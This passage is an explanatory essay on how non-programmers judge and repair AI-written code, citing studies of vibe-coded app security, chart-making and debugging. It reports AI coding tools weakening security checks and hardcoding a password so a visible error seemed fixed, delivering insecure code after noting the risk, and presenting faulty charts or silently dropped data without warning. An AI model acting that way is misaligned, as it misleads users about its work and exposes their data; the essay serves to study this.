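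The code was hidden, so knowing computer science could not have helped students read it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that students who knew more computer science may have learned to break a problem into parts, or may have had a better vocabulary for describing programs. The earlier experiments with swapped terms are evidence against vocabulary being the main reason. These students may also have tested their applications more thoroughly. Unlike the beginners who worked with Codex, the students in this study had to judge the results themselves, so their scores reflect both gulfs.

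There is better evidence that the requests mattered. An expert who had not seen the applications graded each student's requests for clarity and organisation. These grades had a correlation of 0.48 with the application scores, higher than for either computer science or the essay. The study can't prove that clearer requests caused the better results, but the correlation is what one would expect if people still had to spell out what they wanted. Frequent use of language models was no substitute for clear requests, since students who used them more tended to do somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.26).

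The correlation with writing was no higher for the application with uninformative labels than for adding a feature. The researchers had expected writing to matter most for that application, because the model could not rely on what it had learned in training about applications such as meal planners.

### Requirements the user does not know about

In all of these experiments, somebody else had already decided what the program should do. The examples showed that the grocery bill had to be rounded, and the students in Zurich had a complete application to copy. People who build software for themselves, like the non-developers in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, get no finished sample.

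Suppose the secretary's membership page keeps names, addresses and payments in a database. Someone has to decide whether the secretary, the committee, every member or anyone who comes across the web address may read it. The secretary wants to keep strangers out, but a paper list in a drawer is private without further instructions, and the secretary may assume that a page made for one person's use is private too. A secretary who assumes this doesn't know there is an access rule to set, which is a different problem from forgetting to mention the rule or phrasing it badly.

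None of the experiments could have detected this kind of failure. The tasks in Zurich did not involve a server, the shared computer that would normally hold such a database. A student who overlooked a button in the sample application would see from the notice that a feature remained untried. The secretary gets no such notice, and the page looks the same whether or not strangers can read the data behind it.

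The secretary may not have considered what to do about a member who has paid half the fee, but they would understand the question immediately and could probably answer it. But a question about database permissions might mean nothing to them, even though they care a great deal about the consequences.

### Which of these failures can better models repair?

Bad wording is the easiest problem to fix, because the request already contains the information and the model only has to interpret it correctly. The failure to add up the values at the end of each line came from misinterpreting a clear sentence, and better language models help most directly with this kind of error. Some requests will remain ambiguous, but most of those would puzzle a human programmer too.

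A model can fill in a missing requirement only if it can find the information elsewhere. A good model can supply a convention, such as rounding a bill to the nearest cent, but the date a subscription runs out depends on the club's rules. Suppose two secretaries whose clubs follow different rules both type "Show who owes a subscription". If a model has only that sentence to go on and writes the same page for both, it will get at least one of them wrong, however capable it is. It has to look in the club's rule book, ask before it starts, or make the rule a setting that the secretary can change. A better model may be better at realising that it needs to do one of these things.

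A stronger model may even make an omission harder to spot, because it will more often fill the gap with something plausible, like the calendar-year rule. The student with the grocery bill discovered the missing instruction because the result was visibly wrong.

Better models can help most when the user doesn't know that a requirement exists, because the model may know. A competent programmer would keep strangers out of the membership database without being told, and a model can do the same. This works for requirements that nearly everyone shares, but clubs will differ on whether members may see one another's telephone numbers, or whether a former treasurer should keep access. The model has to ask about those, in terms that the secretary can understand. The secretary will give a useful answer to "Should members be able to see each other's addresses?" but may guess if asked about read permissions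 on a table.

The secretary also can't tell whether the model has dealt with such a requirement. Someone who wants a column in a different colour will notice if it's wrong and ask again. But if the model leaves the database open and doesn't mention it, the secretary has no reason to ask again.

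## What can running a program show someone who cannot read it?

How far the gulf of evaluation widens for non-programmers depends on what they want to know. A club secretary can run the membership page and see at once if the names are in the wrong order, and for many purposes running it is enough. But non-programmers have to guess the rule in the code from the cases they have seen, and some of the things they care about never appear on the screen.

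Ordinary use reveals some things about a program, such as its layout, a button that does nothing, or a wrong total. A non-programmer can learn nearly as much about these as a programmer can. To recognise a wrong total, a non-programmer needs another figure to compare it with, but reading the code wouldn't supply that figure either.

Other properties are visible only with unusual input. The calendar-year rule on the membership page becomes apparent in January. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a live website whose sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. A comment in the code was a reminder to add that check later. An owner who signs in with the correct password sees what they expect. Typing a wrong password would expose the fault in seconds, but someone has to think of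 trying it.

Some properties of a program are not visible in use. Signing in to a site feels the same whether it stores passwords as people typed them or only in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse, as a well-built site does. If a site can email users their old passwords, it must have kept them in a recoverable form, but most sites that store passwords this way never send such an email.

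Whether a program will be easy to change later is just as hard to see from running it. The AI might write the twelve-month rule once and refer to it wherever needed, or it might copy the rule into the members' list, the reminder email and the treasurer's report. Both versions behave the same until the club changes its rule and the AI updates only two of the three copies. Deng and colleagues traced 110 security flaws to changes that an AI had made in one place and not in others. In one application, the AI had added an access check for new functions but left eleven older ones unprotected.

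### A script that deletes too much

A three-line program is enough to show how little a successful run may prove. Horowitz and Heer (2026), in *ShellVis*, gave a script of the kind a code assistant might write to people testing their tool for programmers. A web service keeps a folder for each user inside a folder called "users", and some users have asked it to delete their accounts. The script should go through a list of their names and delete each one's folder. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

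```
while read NAME; do
  rm -rf "users/$NAME"
done < delete.txt
```

The first line takes the next name from the list. The second deletes the folder with that name and everything in it. Because of `-f`, it doesn't ask for confirmation and shows no error if the folder doesn't exist. The third line ends the loop and names the file that contains the list.

Suppose the list contains "ana", "ben", a blank line and "carla". The script deletes `users/ana` and then `users/ben`. The blank line adds no name, so the next instruction becomes "delete `users/`", and the computer removes the whole folder, with every user's files. The script then tries to delete `users/carla`, which no longer exists, and finishes without an error message.

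Someone who can read the second line might notice the problem. The line joins "users/" to an entry from the list, and a careful reader may ask what happens if that entry is blank. They could still miss it, but the code contains everything they need to spot it, and the fix is a single condition that skips blank lines.

A non-programmer who tries the script on a clean list of three names will find that those three folders are gone and the others are still there. This is good evidence that the script handles clean lists, but it doesn't show what happens when a list contains blank lines. The user can't tell from the screen either, because the script prints nothing whether it deletes three folders or all of them. Even after the script has deleted every folder, the most obvious check would succeed, because Ana, Ben and Carla's folders are gone, as they asked. The user also has to check that everybody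 else's folder is still there.

Running a program may reveal a mistake only after the damage is done. Trying the membership page is harmless, since the secretary can close the window if the list is wrong. But trying the deletion script on the real folder deletes the files, and they don't go to the recycle bin. Programs that send emails or charge bank cards have the same problem. Programmers are wary of this too. Three of the seven in Horowitz and Heer's study said they first have the computer print a dangerous command instead of running it. Others make backups, although one of them said this is easy to forget.

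A non-programmer can copy the "users" folder and try the script on the copy, with a deliberately messy list. This is a sensible precaution, but they need to know that the script can do harm and have some assurance that it will touch only the copy, neither of which is apparent from running the script.

### How much do clean trials prove?

Suppose that one list in a hundred contains a blank line, and that the user tries the script safely on lists drawn at random from those it will meet in practice. Each trial has a 99% chance of missing the fault. Two trials both miss it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. In general, if a fault shows on a fraction p of inputs, n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For twenty trials:

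0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So a user who makes twenty trials, which is a good deal of work, still has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Here is the chance of missing faults of different frequencies:

| Fault shows on | 5 trials | 20 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 1% of inputs | 95% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

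A few trials therefore usually reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If the service runs the script every week, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.99⁵²) that at least one list in the first year will contain a blank line, which is enough to make the script delete everything.

The same formula shows which fault rates a run of clean trials can rule out. Statisticians usually give a 95% upper bound, which is the highest fault rate p at which n clean trials in a row would still happen one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n when p is small, because (1 − p)ⁿ is then close to e⁻ᵖⁿ and e⁻³ is about 0.05. After twenty clean trials, the fault could still show on up to about 15% of inputs. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

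These figures are optimistic because they assume that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the program will later receive. A user who types out a short list to try the script is unlikely to include a blank line, and without one the fault never appears, however many trials the user runs. Trials can also be too similar to count separately. If the secretary checks twenty members on 5 December, all twenty trials test the same date, and the calendar-year fault depends on the date.

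The arithmetic also assumes that users recognise every failure they see. If they notice only a fraction r of failures, the chance of missing the fault rises to (1 − pr)ⁿ. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of trials and the user notices it half the time it appears. The chance of missing it in twenty trials is then about 90%, instead of 82%. A single look is enough to catch a broken layout, because p and r are both close to 1, but no number of trials will show a user how a site stores passwords, because r is 0.

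A well-chosen trial, however, reveals far more than a random one. One list with a blank line exposes the fault in the deletion script, and one January date exposes the fault in the membership page. Reading the code is a good way to find the right trial, but knowing the work can help too. The person who keeps the list may know that colleagues leave blank lines when they paste in names. But choosing the right input doesn't help when no input produces a visible difference.

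### A website that worked

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It attracted a lot of attention at the end of January 2026, and its founder said publicly that AI had written all of the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a way to read and change its entire database.

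To display a website, a browser downloads some of the site's code, which anyone can inspect. Moltbook's code contained the address of its database and a key for connecting to it. This was not a mistake in itself, because Moltbook used Supabase, a database service that lets a visitor's browser contact the database directly with a public key. The data should be protected by "row-level security", a set of database rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook didn't have these rules, so the public key gave anyone access to the whole database.

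The database held 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to accounts with other companies. Wiz edited a post on the live site to confirm that outsiders could also change the data.

None of this stopped Moltbook from working. A site with no database protection can seem to work better than one with incomplete access rules. If protection is on but no rule lets visitors read posts, the page comes up empty and the owner notices at once. If protection is off, every page loads, so someone who judges the site by using it would prefer the unprotected version.

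The repair was also hard to judge. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team closed the tables of agents and owners at 23:29. A second fix protected the private messages at 00:13. Wiz then found that anyone could still alter posts, which the team addressed with a third fix. Six minutes later, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses, and the fourth fix came at 01:00. An ordinary visitor would have had little chance of telling these stages apart. The team learned that more work remained because knowledgeable outsiders kept testing.

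The Moltbook case shows that a busy, working site can leave its users' private data open to anyone. It doesn't show what a programmer would have caught and a non-programmer missed, because the founder, who has spoken of a "vision for the technical architecture", may well be able to read code. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

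### How common are hidden flaws?

Deng and colleagues looked for security flaws in a much larger sample. They searched GitHub, a site where people publish code, for traces of two AI tools. For example, Claude Code leaves a settings folder called ".claude", and Lovable, a service that builds websites from requests, puts its name in a part of the page that visitors don't see. From the 74,800 projects they found, the researchers removed very small and very large ones, tutorials, and projects with almost no documentation. They then kept only those in which AI had made the first recorded change and accounted for at least 90% of all changes and lines of code.

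That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. Half had more than about 8,000 lines of code, and the typical project went from first to last change in just over eight days. The researchers found 984 web applications live on the internet and chose 200 of them at random.

Two AI coding tools audited each application, using two different sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, where possible by trying a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 1,287 and confirmed 1,186.

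They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and an average of about six per application. They rated 66% of the flaws as high or critical. The most common type was a failure to control who may see or do what, with 339 such flaws across 64% of the applications.

To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers asked two outside experts to audit 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier reports. The experts found nothing new. By the 3/n rule, the researchers could still have missed flaws in up to about 15% of projects, the figure Deng and colleagues give.

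More than half of the flaws (658) broke a security rule that the user's request didn't mention. Deng and colleagues observe that such rules often don't affect what the user sees, so nobody may notice that they are missing. They also found 13 flaws that arose because the AI relied on something that didn't exist. In one case, it called a non-existent encryption command, and the program handled the error by continuing without encryption. Most inventions of this sort break the program, so people find and correct them during development. Judging a program by using it therefore leaves in the mistakes that have no visible effect.

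Judging a program by using it can also create flaws. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws to repairs in which the AI dealt with a visible error by weakening a security check. In one application, users had trouble signing in, so the AI added a second way to sign in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The problem then appeared fixed to anyone testing the page.

The study has no comparison group of hand-written applications, so we cannot conclude from the 91% figure that AI writes less secure applications than people do. Deng and colleagues do include rates from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, whose rate for access-control failures is 3.74%, against 64% in the study. But they offer those rates only for reference, because the two sets of data differ in what they cover and how people looked for flaws. Four audits per application followed by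 trial attacks might also find many flaws in hand-written applications.

The study also did not record who built the applications. Claude Code began as a tool for people comfortable with typed commands, and many of its users are programmers. The Claude Code and Lovable projects had similar results when analysed separately, but neither group is a sample of non-programmers. The study does establish that serious flaws were common in AI-written applications that somebody had considered good enough to put online.

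A follow-up experiment comes closer to the non-programmer's position. The researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked a newer model for the same feature. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the same flaw or a similar one came back in 26% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced this to 11%. With detailed technical instructions, the rate was 46%, apparently because the AI followed them more literally and used its own judgement less. A stronger model did no better than the standard one.

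So a non-programmer can improve the odds of getting secure code with a few ordinary words, but can't tell from the screen whether the code is secure. For about a fifth of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs produced a mixture of secure and insecure code. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the AI noted the risk in its own record of its work but still delivered the insecure code. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw, and someone who never opens the file won't see a comment in the code.

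### Who is supposed to notice?

Lovable markets itself to people who don't program, so data exposures on its sites are especially relevant to them. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports an analysis of 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, carried out by Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm, and the newspaper Handelsblatt. In 24,664 of the projects, visitors who had not signed in received database records. Some records are meant to be public, such as a shop's products, but in 7,403 cases they contained email addresses, and the analysts also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers. Some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data, which is a less likely explanation for the passport numbers. The sample doesn't represent all Lovable projects, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

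Some exposures have a simpler cause that a non-programmer could understand. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases that another security firm, Red Access, had found, including an application that revealed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Researchers told Axios that some AI building tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. The head of Replit, one of the companies involved, replied that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. Another company, Base44, said that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. A switch marked "public" or "private" is much easier for a non-programmer to check than row-level security rules, provided they know to look for it.

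Suppliers nevertheless leave the user responsible for both. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces a public vulnerability record that lists inadequate row-level security in Lovable-built sites as a critical flaw. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

KIberblick advises owners to review the access rules and then test the application with an account that should have no rights. The secretary could do part of this by signing in as an ordinary member and trying to open the treasurer's list. If the list appears, there is certainly a fault, but if it doesn't, the page may just be hiding it while the database remains open. Wiz reached Moltbook's records by sending requests straight to the database, so a test using only the site's own pages would have missed the problem.

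## How do people who do not program check and repair AI-written code?

A well-chosen test can expose a hidden fault, but only if someone thinks to run it. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how often people check AI-written code and what they do when it goes wrong. Its 162 participants, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals, all answered the same questions.

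### What vibe coders say they do

All three groups had difficulty prompting the AI. In every group, the median answer to "I usually reprompt several times to get usable results" was 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they felt confused about what the AI had understood. Their opinions of the code were also similar, and experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation in answers to each statement about quality. Most participants thought the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed.

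The groups did differ in how they dealt with problems. These are the median answers to the seven statements about checking and repair, with the share of variation in the ranked answers that goes with experience:

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ask again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.5% |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6.8% |
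| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5% |
| I trust code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

Only the differences in asking again and giving up are statistically significant, and both are modest. Non-developers asked again more than professionals did and gave up more than either of the other groups.

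Fawzy and colleagues also asked how often people check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and about 45% of novices said often. Non-developers tended to choose lower frequencies and were the only group in which anyone answered "never". Yet all three groups in the table say they test or review code carefully, perhaps because they mean different things by it. A professional may have read the code, while a non-developer can honestly agree after only clicking through the finished page.

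Non-developers are more likely than professionals to say that they stopped debugging because they couldn't understand the code, but they don't seem to abandon more work. The groups did not differ significantly on another statement, about abandoning a task when the AI's output becomes too messy or buggy.

Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception-action gap". People with little experience know in general that AI-written code can hide mistakes, but are less able to find and repair them. They offer this as a hypothesis and mention other explanations. The groups may share opinions because they have all read the same warnings about AI, and asking the AI again may just be an efficient way to work. The awareness is also very general, since someone can agree that AI-written code hides deeper problems without having heard of database access rules.

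To find out which part of experience mattered, the researchers ran a regression, which estimated the separate effects of experience group, weekly hours of vibe coding, how long the person had been vibe coding, and weekly hours of other coding. With each step up the scale for other coding, the odds of checking more often were 1.15 times as high, and the odds of relying more on asking again were 0.85 times as high. Five steps would about double the odds for checking (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0) and more than halve them for asking again (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). People who had been vibe coding for longer also relied less on asking again. With the other factors held constant, experience group made no significant difference.

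This suggests that practice matters more than whether someone is classed as a developer. Programming experience is still relevant, since much of the difference between the groups is in coding by other means, which 46% of the non-developers never did. None of the factors in the regression significantly predicted giving up, the habit most closely tied to reading code.

All these answers are self-reported, and professionals may overstate how carefully they check because they know they should. The groups are also approximate. Of the 96 participants who had also reported their experience four weeks earlier, 25 now put themselves in a different group, though only one moved between non-developer and professional.

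Professionals and non-developers both have difficulty with requests, but that doesn't mean non-developers ask as well as professionals do. The two groups attempt different work. Among professionals, 69% use vibe coding for their jobs, compared with 28% of non-developers. Non-developers also said they give the AI less context, such as data, examples or files. And the number of times people ask again depends on how many faults they notice, so a secretary who doesn't notice the calendar-year rule asks only once.

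### Judging by eye

Spreadsheet users were judging generated formulas by their results before the term "vibe coding" existed. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 20 data analysts using GridBook, a spreadsheet that turns ordinary language into formulas. GridBook showed the user's words, the formula and the result, so the analysts could have compared them, but they relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result and seldom read the formula or tested it rigorously. They also found the formulas hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

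In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people making charts with ChatGPT, which writes and runs code to draw them. None had training in data analysis or design, or experience with programming or tools such as Excel. Each had three tasks using data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They had no time limit, and then wrote down three to five findings from the charts.

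The researchers classed 22 of the 178 charts as unusable and another 20 as barely usable. Twenty-six of the 60 sessions included at least one of these charts or a false finding. Participants still gave ChatGPT's output average ratings of 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for confidence. Eight of them voiced some distrust of ChatGPT, but the researchers observed only three attempts to check the data or calculations behind a chart.

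Looking harder at a chart would not always have helped. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and takings that were nearly identical, except that the trends ran in opposite directions. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one chart and added them up for the other. Suppose a studio makes two films costing $50 million each in one year and four costing $30 million each in the next. Its total spending rises from $100 million to $120 million, while the average cost per film falls from $50 million to $30 million. Both charts would be accurate, but the calculation is hidden, like the rule behind the secretary's red rows, so someone who sees only one chart may not realise that there was a choice to make.

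Participants also wrote down 11 false findings after misreading the charts. They copied none of these from ChatGPT, and ten were based on badly designed or cluttered charts.

When participants did notice a problem, they often couldn't repair it. They tried 16 times to make a cluttered chart clearer and failed 11 times. One said that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". ChatGPT presented all 42 unusable or barely usable charts without identifying any of them as a problem, although it suggested an optional improvement for 30.

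Taking more control didn't reliably help. In 37 sessions, participants specified a chart's design or questioned ChatGPT's output, and in the other 23 they left those decisions to ChatGPT. The number of design flaws per chart did not differ detectably between the two groups, but every unusable chart came from the more active sessions. Some of those participants asked for things that could not work, such as a different colour for each of 700 items. But an unusable chart may have led participants to question the output, so the difference doesn't show that taking control caused the failures.

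Obvious failures may become rarer. The researchers sent the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither produced an unusable chart, whereas ChatGPT had produced four. But Claude's charts often left out data points with no warning, which is much harder to notice than a broken chart.

The participants were aged 18 to 30, mostly students, and had nothing at stake. A club secretary who has to answer to the members might check more. But the participants could see the whole chart, whereas many faults in a program don't appear on the screen.

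Some people ask the AI to do the checking. *A vibe coding learning design to enhance EFL students' talking* (2025) describes a student of English as a foreign language who made a writing game with Lovable. She tested it by telling the AI to explain how the game worked, play it and share its experience. She rated the game a success because it felt like a futuristic video game, but its "Start Writing Quest" button appears not to work, which she could have discovered by pressing it. This is only one student, and she had reached the limit on free messages, so she might not have been able to get the button repaired anyway.

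### Looking for mistakes after a warning

People may check so little because they trust the AI too much, but a warning was not enough to solve the problem in an experiment that Fawzy and colleagues cite. In that experiment, reported in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. They asked the participants to find the shortcomings in eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales.

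Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The base payment was $8, with another $6 for the three best performers.

Participants never saw the code. A Llama 3.1 model wrote and ran it, then described its method and results in ordinary language. The researchers corrected any descriptions that didn't match the code. Participants therefore had to judge whether the AI's approach was sensible, but did not need to look for programming mistakes.

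Participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Many were found by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it had tried only $1,000. Half the participants noticed. In another, the AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales, and most participants missed that it had ignored holidays, even though they had the marketing knowledge needed to notice. They were generally better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones.

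Other flaws made the results hard to use. The AI's output gave a "mean squared error" of about 133,936,095 for its sales predictions, which means little to most people. The square root, about 11,573, would have been in the same units as the sales figures and given a rough idea of how far off the predictions were.

Virk and Liu then showed 18 new participants the AI's method as separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the researchers added alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, although many were too technical for participants to assess. The groups are too small to show which version is better.

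Overconfidence probably doesn't explain all the missed flaws in the experiment, because participants had a warning, a reason to look and an explanation in plain language. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. It also had no group of programmers or data scientists, who might have missed many of the same flaws because several had nothing to do with code. For example, being able to read Python would not have helped anyone think of holidays.

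### Asking again

Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding" in 2025, said that he pasted error messages back to the AI "with no comment" and that this usually fixed the problem. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) quotes the remark but points out that Karpathy is an expert who doesn't need to vibe code.

*Vibe coding* (2025), a study of recorded sessions, describes other people who work this way. One pasted errors from the browser with the words "Please fix it". Another used the errors and the program's behaviour to guess at the cause, then checked the guess in the browser or the code.

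Pasting an error message can work well because it usually includes the type of error and the line where the program stopped, and the AI can use those details even if the user can't. But if the program runs and puts the wrong names in red, there is no error message, so the user has to describe the problem.

Even with an error message, repeated repairs can bring back the same error. In *RECAP*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded students on a university software engineering course as they used AI to add features to Zulip, a messaging program for teams. In 29% of the 2,034 recorded requests, students asked the AI to explain an error, and in 6% they asked it to evaluate something. One student spent 11 minutes on an error that came up three times. Each time, the AI made a superficial repair that led to a new error and then back to the original one. This student was studying software engineering,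 so such loops can also happen to people who can read code.

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*. Of the 96 that discussed how sessions develop, 49 reported similar loops, in which repeated requests and repairs never reached a working result. Forty-six reported that the AI lost track of earlier parts of the work, which can cause a loop even when the user's corrections are good. These counts do not show how often either problem happens, and the review makes no finding about whether novices get stuck more than experts.

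Most accounts of vibe coding are more positive. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the earlier review on which Fawzy and colleagues based their survey, collected 132 experiences from blogs, forums and reports. People described quick success in 64% of them. Another 13% involved a struggle with requests, occasionally over hundreds of rounds, and 11% ended in breakdown or abandonment. But people who reported success may have missed a fault, so the 64% does not measure how many programs were correct.

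### What a poor judgement does to the next request

Suppose a member paid on 20 December and the membership page shows them in red on 2 January. The secretary knows this is wrong, but not why. The request may not have said how long a subscription lasts. The AI may have misread the request, or understood it and made a mistake in the code. Or someone may have entered the wrong payment date.

Each of these needs a different fix, from adding a requirement to correcting the club's records. The request "This member has paid, please fix it" fits them all, so it reports a problem but gives the AI little help in finding the cause. A programmer who sees `year` in the code can instead write, "Count twelve months from the last payment."

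The secretary also has to judge whether the repair worked. Suppose the AI has four possible repairs and tries them in random order until the secretary is satisfied. One introduces the twelve-month rule, one makes an exception for this member, and two have no visible effect. The rule and the exception both remove the red from the member's row, and each is equally likely to come first. Half the time, the secretary will accept the exception and leave the fault in place for everyone else.

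The secretary will also finish sooner. Random guessing takes 2.5 attempts on average to reach the correct repair but only about 1.7 to reach one that removes the red, so poor judgement makes the repair look quicker. A capable AI can inspect the code and will do much better than guessing, but the secretary still can't tell from that one row which repair the AI chose.

Evidence supports parts of this argument. The survey measured how much people say they rely on asking again, and the chart study recorded failed repairs directly. Beginners using Codex knew from automatic tests that their programs were wrong, but often changed the wrong part of their requests.

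People also undo good repairs. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) found that 84% of students, who were debugging code themselves without AI, reversed some of their earlier changes. Of all the students, 45% reversed at least one correct change, bringing back an error they had already fixed. These reversals are consistent with students not being able to tell which changes helped, but the counts don't establish the reason.

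The link between reading code and making better corrections is still an inference, because none of these studies compared corrections by people who could and couldn't read the code and then tracked how each correction affected the program. Repairs can also fail for other reasons. *FlowCheck* (2026) used the same scripted requests to create, extend, reorganise and modify four applications with each of three AI systems. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system. Poor corrections by a user can't explain these failures, because the researchers wrote the requests in advance.

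Task difficulty also matters. One student in the course that He and colleagues recorded gave the AI the full assignment for each of two features. The first feature worked after eight follow-up requests. The second involved more parts of the program and an outside service, and caused a cascade of errors that took longer to resolve.

The student's follow-ups on the first feature also show that a useful correction need not mention code. They began with broad instructions and ended with precise reports such as "full stop is also becoming part of the link", which anyone who tried the feature and looked closely at the link could have written. The secretary could likewise compare several members and report, "Everyone who paid in December turned red on 1 January." This comes close to stating the faulty rule, and it requires attention to dates but no knowledge of Python. The secretary can't report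 a fault this way if it leaves no such pattern on the screen.

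## How much does being able to read code help?

A programmer can read the code to look for faults that haven't yet shown on the screen. If this usually works, the secretary's difficulty in judging the membership page comes mostly from being unable to read code. But if people who can read the code also approve faulty programs, part of the gulf of evaluation has another cause, and learning Python would not close that part.

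### What professionals do with an AI's code

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 other developers. All of them had at least three years of professional experience.

Eleven of the 13 developers were adding features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, and others revised one the agent had drafted. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per request. These developers could still judge the work because they handed it over in small pieces.

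Nine of the 13 developers worked in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. Another wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing program. The other three had unfamiliar tasks, such as building a login system, and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. These three judged the result much as the secretary does, but they knew enough about software to be suspicious at the right moments, whereas the secretary would not know whether to refuse a package.

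In the survey, 33 developers described small, simple tasks as suitable for an agent and 1 described them as unsuitable. For complex tasks, 3 said suitable and 16 said unsuitable. Two thought agents suited work that depends on business rules, such as when a subscription expires, or on specialist knowledge, and 15 thought they did not. Twelve developers said that an agent could not replace human decisions, and nobody said that it could.

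Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents through AI projects on GitHub and collected all their data between August and October 2025. METR's time horizons have become much longer since then, so developers may now trust agents with more. Huang's developers may also be unusually careful, since only about 45% of the professionals surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues said they always check AI-written code. More importantly, Huang's study describes how developers review code but doesn't measure how many faults they catch. One developer had moved a project to a new framework in three days and did not think anyone had found a bug since. That is encouraging, but a developer whose review had missed bugs might say the same.

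In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software with AI and talked through what they were doing. The programmers scanned the code for familiar patterns, seldom reading it line by line, and then tried the application.

Expertise sometimes helped programmers repair a problem. One programmer got a blank screen, which a non-programmer would have noticed just as easily, and quickly identified the error in the browser's error log. The same programmer realised that the application was connecting to the wrong database and corrected the setting by hand. In other cases, expertise helped programmers notice the problem. One rejected suggestions that relied on functions that didn't exist, and another recognised that some working code was far too complicated to maintain, which a user would not see on the screen.

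Sarkar and Drosos conclude that expertise is essential to successful vibe coding, but they limit this conclusion to people who have that expertise. They considered comparing programmers with non-programmers but dropped the idea because none of their videos showed a non-programmer. The programmers were also performing for an audience. One skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving.

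### How often do readers miss faults?

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well programmers can judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with a description and an AI-written assertion for each function, and asked them to decide whether the assertion was right, assuming the function itself worked.

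One function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1. A faulty assertion for this function keeps the repeats from the first list, so it checks for 1, 1 and wrongly reports an error.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Put another way, they approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the faulty ones. If half of all assertions are faulty, the share of approved assertions that are correct is:

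74 ÷ (74 + 51) ≈ 59%

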